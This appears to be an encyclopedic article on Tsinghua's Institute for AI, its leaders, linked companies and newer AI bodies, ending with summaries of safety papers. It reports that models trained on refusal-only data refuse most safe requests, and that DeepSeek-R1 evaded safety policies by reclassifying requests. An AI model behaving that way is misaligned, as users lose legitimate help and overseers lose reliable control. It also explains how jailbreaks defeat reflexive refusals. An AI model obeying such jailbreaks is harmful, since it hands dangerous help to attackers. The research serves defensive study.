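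The paper recommended working on the dual-space and single-space designs at the same time, because it was uncertain how far either would get. The brain was poorly understood, and it was unclear how much deep learning would gain from better algorithms. The term "third-generation AI" had some success in China. In a 2024 paper, Xiao listed third-generation AI among the attempts to unify the schools of AI, alongside an older Chinese proposal called mechanistic AI theory.

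### The diagnosis after large models

Zhang, Zhu and Su wrote that no single approach could reach true human intelligence. Since then, companies have trained large neural networks, mostly on text, and have got much further than readers of the article would have expected. The article describes models with up to hundreds of billions of parameters as a problem, because with limited data, many different large models fit the training examples well but differ widely on new ones. The English version, *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence* (2023), has newer references on robustness, but none of its 93 references is about large language models. The year 2021 in its identifier suggests that Zhang, Zhu and Su submitted it before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

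In January 2026 Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who founded the large-model company Zhipu AI, said that large models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam had been rising fast since 2025, according to Sina Tech's *智谱创始人唐杰:AI大模型“人类终极测试”能力正快速提升* (2026). The exam consists of very hard questions from many disciplines.

A defender of the article could argue, with some justification, that large models do combine knowledge with data, since they learn from text full of human knowledge and can use tools that work with symbols, such as calculators. Large models are also fairly close to the single-space design, which turns words into vectors and leaves the rest to neural networks. But the article predicted that this design would need outside knowledge, through language rules or knowledge graphs, and most of the gains have come without it. Huang Minlie's complaints about inconsistent long texts and poor logic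 also no longer describe the best models well.

The diagnosis has held up better on explainability and robustness, which were Zhang's main concerns in 2019. A user can't learn from a high test score why a model gave an answer or whether a small change to the question would spoil it. In *新一代知识工程* ("A new generation of knowledge engineering"), a report on a specialist meeting, the China Computer Federation (2025) still listed made-up answers and a lack of interpretability among the problems of large models, and suggested that structured knowledge could help with both. But knowledge graphs are expensive to build and often incomplete, and they generalise less well than language models. How to combine knowledge graphs and language models effectively was still an open question.

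THUAI has since moved towards large models itself and opened a centre for foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. Tsinghua University announced the centre in *Tsinghua Launches Foundation Model Research Center*.

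## New leadership and new AI bodies at Tsinghua, 2021 to 2026

Zhang Yaoxue, a computer scientist, had become dean of THUAI by the time it opened the foundation model centre. Zhang Bo, then in his late eighties, attended the ceremony as honorary dean. Sun Maosong, executive vice dean since at least September 2019, stayed on.

### The change of dean

Zhang Bo handed over leadership of the institute between May 2019 and December 2023. He was still head when he announced the third-generation AI programme in May 2019, as Xinhua reported. The later limit comes from the launch of the foundation model centre. Tsinghua's announcement of the launch is undated, but Wang Xiqin attended as president of the university, a post he held from February 2022 to December 2023.

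The same announcement is the latest clear evidence of who leads THUAI. Zhang Yaoxue may still be dean in December 2026, but this is unconfirmed.

It is also unclear whether the new dean, Zhang Yaoxue, changed much. There is no record of a new policy under his name, and Sun's long stay in the second post suggests continuity. There is only slight evidence of a turn from theory to engineering. The Chinese Academy of Engineering elected Zhang Yaoxue in 2007, according to Tsinghua University, whereas Zhang Bo belongs to the Academy of Sciences. At the launch, Zhang Yaoxue also said he hoped the centre would help with "industrialization" as well as with research and the development of Tsinghua's AI disciplines. The success of large models elsewhere is probably a better explanation for the institute's new interest in them than the change of dean.

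### The Foundation Model Research Center

Sun became the centre's chief scientist and Tang Jie its director, with Huang Minlie and Liu Zhiyuan as deputy directors. Tang, Huang and Liu all came from the computer science department, so this centre too began with existing staff. Tsinghua planned to bring in experts from other departments and outside the university.

Wang called foundation models crucial to general AI and asked the centre to balance individual and collective interests, applied and theoretical research, and development and security. Balancing "development and security" is a standard phrase in Chinese policy, and the Chinese word for "security" also means "safety", so Wang may have meant anything from preventing harmful outputs to protecting the state. He attached no budget, test or rule to it. He was more specific about national aims, asking for the Party's unified leadership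 and for Chinese control of key technologies. Wu Jianping, who directs the Zhongguancun Laboratory, said he hoped for breakthroughs in security.

Representatives of Zhipu AI, the computer science department, a think tank centre and the industry department of Qinghai, a province in western China, gave speeches. Zhipu AI therefore had a supporting part in the ceremony, but it was closely tied to the centre because Tang had founded the company. Shi Yuanchun, the head of THUAI's human–computer interaction centre, attended as president of Qinghai University.

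Tang's group had been building large models for some time. His slides for a talk called *GLM* carry the names of both the centre and the Knowledge Engineering Group, his laboratory in the computer science department. They list a model with 10 billion parameters from December 2021, one with 130 billion from August 2022, and the chatbot ChatGLM from March 2023.

GLM, short for General Language Model, learns by "autoregressive blank infilling". Roughly, the software removes a stretch of words from a text, for example "Beijing, the capital" from "Tsinghua is in Beijing, the capital of China". The model reads the text on both sides of the gap and fills it in one word at a time. Each correct word makes similar guesses more likely in future. OpenAI's GPT models, by contrast, learn to predict the next word using only the words before it.

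The slides also show how closely Tang measured his work against OpenAI's. He paired ChatGPT with ChatGLM, the image generator DALL·E with his group's CogView, and the programming model Codex with CodeGeeX, and he wrote that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had revealed a generational gap in large-model research. He was largely trying to catch up with an American company's products. This is hard to reconcile with Qiu Yong's argument in 2018 that AI could not advance without new theory, because OpenAI had advanced a long way mainly by making networks larger and training them on more data.

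The centre can be partly defended even on Qiu's terms. Blank infilling is a new idea about how to train a model, and researchers who want a theory of large models need models whose workings they can examine. Wang also asked for theoretical work, and there is no sign that THUAI closed its Fundamental Theories centre to make room for the new one. But the people running the new centre were known mainly for building language systems, and most of what Tang presented under its name was a list of models.

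### Zhipu AI, ModelBest and Shengshu

Zhipu AI came out of the Knowledge Engineering Group, where its chief scientist Tang, chief executive Zhang Peng and chairman Liu Debing met, according to Caixin Global's *This Trio Is Charting the Course for China's Leading AI Developer* (2026). THUAI is connected to the company through Tang's post at the foundation model centre and the speech at its launch. These links are too weak to call Zhipu a company of the institute. The Wire China's *Tsinghua's Central Role in China's AI Revolution* (2026) credits the university as a whole with Zhipu and many other start-ups, which is a safer attribution.

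In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce put Zhipu on its Entity List, saying that the company's AI research helped to modernise the Chinese military. Exporters now need a US licence to sell the company American technology, including advanced chips. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. Americans had made a similar complaint about Google's Chinese partners in 2018, but the US government did not act on it then.

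Zhipu has kept growing despite the restrictions. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in early 2026, and Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) describes it as the first listed company in the world whose core business is general-purpose foundation models. Its market value reached HK$1 trillion (about US$128 billion) on 22 June, after the release of GLM-5.2. The model can take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, five times as many as its predecessor. Caixin Global reported that in late June GLM-5.2 ranked second in the world at building web pages, a fairly narrow test of a model's ability, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

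Zhipu now wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of Chinese views on advanced AI. The post connects this goal with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

The other two companies have similar personal ties to THUAI. Liu Zhiyuan, the foundation model centre's deputy director, co-founded ModelBest, which specialises in language models small enough to run on phones and other devices. Zhu Jun, the head of the Fundamental Theories centre, co-founded Shengshu, which makes the video generator Vidu. Neither tie shows that THUAI owns part of the company or directs its research.

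Both companies were well established by 2026, though much less prominent than Zhipu. Huanqiu's *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026) listed them with Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi among the most representative Chinese AI organisations at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's June conference. The academy also began working with ModelBest on a start-up accelerator.

### Newer AI bodies at Tsinghua

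Since 2020 Tsinghua has founded several other AI bodies, some with names very close to THUAI's.

| Body | Founded or opened | Head | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for AI Industry Research | December 2020 | Liu Yang | Research with and for companies |
| Institute for AI International Governance | 2020 | Xue Lan | AI policy and international cooperation |
| College of AI | 27 April 2024 | Andrew Yao | Teaching, basic theory and applications |
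| Institute for embodied intelligence and robotics | Late 2025 | Zhang Tao | Robots |
| AI Chemistry and Materials Research Institute | By July 2026 | Omar Yaghi | AI for chemistry and new materials |
| Qingzhi AI Security Hub | 15 July 2026 | – | AI safety |

The Institute for AI Industry Research took on much of the work with companies that THUAI had also promised. Its founder, Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the search engine company Baidu, planned to focus on transport, health care and connected devices, according to Xinhua's *Tsinghua University establishes institute for AI industry research* (2020). Qiu Yong, who had stressed theory at THUAI's founding, wanted this institute to connect universities with industry.

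The early staff of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) came mostly from outside the university. An early AIR newsletter lists former managers and researchers from ByteDance, Haier, Alibaba and Microsoft. Liu Yang, then vice dean, was an exception. He had run the computer science department's Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which is easy to confuse with THUAI in English. Liu has since become dean of AIR, and its *Research Team* page lists Zhang Yaqin as founding dean.

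The Institute for AI International Governance works on policy, and its list of *Academic Members* includes Zhang Bo and Yao. The list also includes Zhang Yaqin and the British computer scientist Stuart Russell, so it looks more like a group of eminent advisers than a staff that moved over from THUAI. In April 2026 the institute began hosting a hub for ethical and responsible AI, which Tsinghua runs with the United Nations University (*United Nations University and Tsinghua University launch the UNU Hub* (2026)). This hub is separate from the Qingzhi hub that Tsinghua opened three months later.

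The College of AI overlaps most with THUAI. Tsinghua University announced the college on the university's 113th anniversary and promised work on the "core foundational theories and architectures of AI", which is close to THUAI's purpose in 2018. Yao, who had headed THUAI's academic committee at its founding, became the college's dean.

Unlike THUAI's centres, the college set out to hire a large staff of its own. Yao (2025) told students that it first appointed senior AI researchers from elsewhere in Tsinghua as adjunct professors. It recruited ten full-time assistant professors in its first year and planned to have 50 full-time professors within five years. Its students can try several research groups before choosing a direction, according to Tsinghua University's College of AI.

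Some of the adjunct posts probably went to people who also belonged to THUAI, because the college and THUAI drew on the same small group of Tsinghua researchers. Adjuncts keep their existing jobs, so the college would have been sharing these people with THUAI more than taking them. There is no evidence that Tsinghua formally moved any THUAI centre or duty to the college. Even so, a young theorist who wanted to work on AI at Tsinghua would have had an obvious reason to consider THUAI in 2018, but by 2025 the college was the more obvious choice.

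Something similar may have happened in robotics. THUAI opened a robotics centre in 2019. GMT8 Press' *Tsinghua University established the institute of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2025) reported that four Tsinghua departments, including automation and computer science, jointly set up an institute on the subject in late 2025 under Zhang Tao. It is unclear whether the old centre became part of it. Omar Yaghi's institute is a clearer case because its subject was never one of THUAI's. Yaghi, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, came from the University of California, Berkeley, to lead it in July 2026.

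### International work on safety

Yao has been the most visible person at Tsinghua on AI safety in recent years. In 2023 he and Zhang Yaqin helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Russell and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. At the fifth meeting, in London in 2026, the participants called on governments to cooperate against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. They warned that within a year, groups with little technical skill would gain some cyberattack abilities that only states then had (Tsinghua University's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences' *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026)). In March the head of the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues, had led a delegation to the College of AI for a seminar on safety.

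The Qingzhi hub opened four months after that visit. Three days later, on 18 July, Yao spoke in Shanghai about a Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of advanced models. He named three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over systems that work for long periods, and "cognitive erosion". The governance institute reported in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) that the event had more than 70 participants and four co-hosts. Three of the co-hosts were from Tsinghua, but THUAI was not among them.

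### Safety research by people close to THUAI

Zhu Jun and younger colleagues have moved from protecting image classifiers to making language models refuse dangerous requests. The two papers below list Tsinghua University and RealAI, the security company that came out of THUAI, among their affiliations, but neither names the institute. They are therefore better evidence of the work of people around THUAI than of the institute's own work.

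The first paper, *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), addresses a weakness in ordinary safety training. A model learns, almost by reflex, to begin its reply to a dangerous request with "sorry". If a user disguises the request so that the reflex fails, which is called a jailbreak, the model often answers in full. The researchers wanted the model to think about the risks before answering.

They began by training it on examples of step-by-step reasoning written by GPT-4o. The model then worked on new requests by itself. At each step it wrote several possible next steps, followed some of them to a final answer, and rated the answer for helpfulness (H) and safety (S), both from −1 to 1. A formula combines the ratings:

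reward = S × H + 2S = S × (H + 2)

H + 2 is always positive, so the reward is positive for safe answers and negative for unsafe ones. Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house. Detailed instructions might have H = 0.9 and S = −0.9, which gives a reward of −2.61. Vague instructions, with H = 0.1 and the same S, get −1.89, so a more useful unsafe answer gets a lower reward. A polite refusal with H = −0.5 and S = 1 gets 1.5. If the question is harmless, a safe and helpful answer with H = 0.9 and S = 1 gets 2.9, so the reward also discourages refusing everything.

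The software passes these rewards back to the earlier steps, pairs better steps with worse ones, and trains the model to prefer the better ones, repeating the process three times. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, a small Llama model trained this way scored 0.88 out of 1 for safe behaviour under two jailbreak methods, 0.15 above the best competing method. When the researchers also let the model search through several answers before replying, it scored 0.94, about level with Anthropic's Claude 3.5. The model also became more helpful. One weakness is that the model grades its own answers, so if it fails to identify why an answer is dangerous, the training can reinforce the mistake.

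*RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler method on smaller models made from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that anyone can download. The paper reported that DeepSeek-R1 often recognised a danger while reasoning but helped anyway. When asked how to hold a large event without the police finding out, it reasoned that the plan might be illegal, then recommended encrypted messaging.

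The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 harmful requests with an instruction to refuse whenever it found a clear risk, and kept only the refusals. They used the resulting 15,000 examples, including 5,000 responses to jailbreaks, to train five models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They had tried giving DeepSeek-R1 detailed safety policies instead, but it sometimes evaded them by reasoning that a dangerous request belonged in a more lenient category.

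The largest model improved a great deal on StrongREJECT, where a lower score is better. Its score fell from 0.25 to 0.00 on plain harmful requests. Under PAIR, a jailbreak in which another AI system keeps rewording the request, it fell from 0.73 to 0.27, so a determined attacker could still succeed fairly often.

The results are less favorable on XSTest, another test, which also includes 250 safe requests. Many of these sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

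| Model size | Unsafe requests refused, before and after | Safe requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.5%, 85.5% | 18.0%, 72.0% |
| 7 billion | 35.5%, 98.0% | 8.4%, 88.8% |
| 8 billion | 24.5%, 87.0% | 6.8%, 35.6% |
| 14 billion | 24.5%, 87.0% | 4.8%, 23.6% |
| 32 billion | 26.5%, 81.0% | 4.8%, 18.8% |

The model with 7 billion parameters refused nearly nine in ten safe requests, which is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' description of "a slight increase in refusals on safe inputs". The likely cause is that refusing was always the right response in the training set, so a model could do well on it without learning to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.

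The paper's claim to have preserved reasoning ability is better supported, though not fully. The largest model's average on five general tests rose from 69.65 to 70.32, but only because it did much better on a test of truthfulness. Its average on the other four, which cover mathematics, science and programming, fell by about one point. Programming scores fell slightly at all five model sizes.

Dong Yinpeng, a co-author of both papers, is now an assistant professor at the College of AI. The college lists among its achievements a 2025 conference paper on moving from "shallow alignment" to "deliberate consideration", which appears to be *STAIR* (Tsinghua University's College of AI). Research by people connected to THUAI has thus begun to appear under the college's name.

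In July 2026 Tsinghua University's Dong warned that the main danger was widening from people who attack or misuse AI systems to include systems that actively deceive people. Training a system to refuse harmful requests does little to prevent deception, because a deceptive system can cause harm even when the request is harmless.
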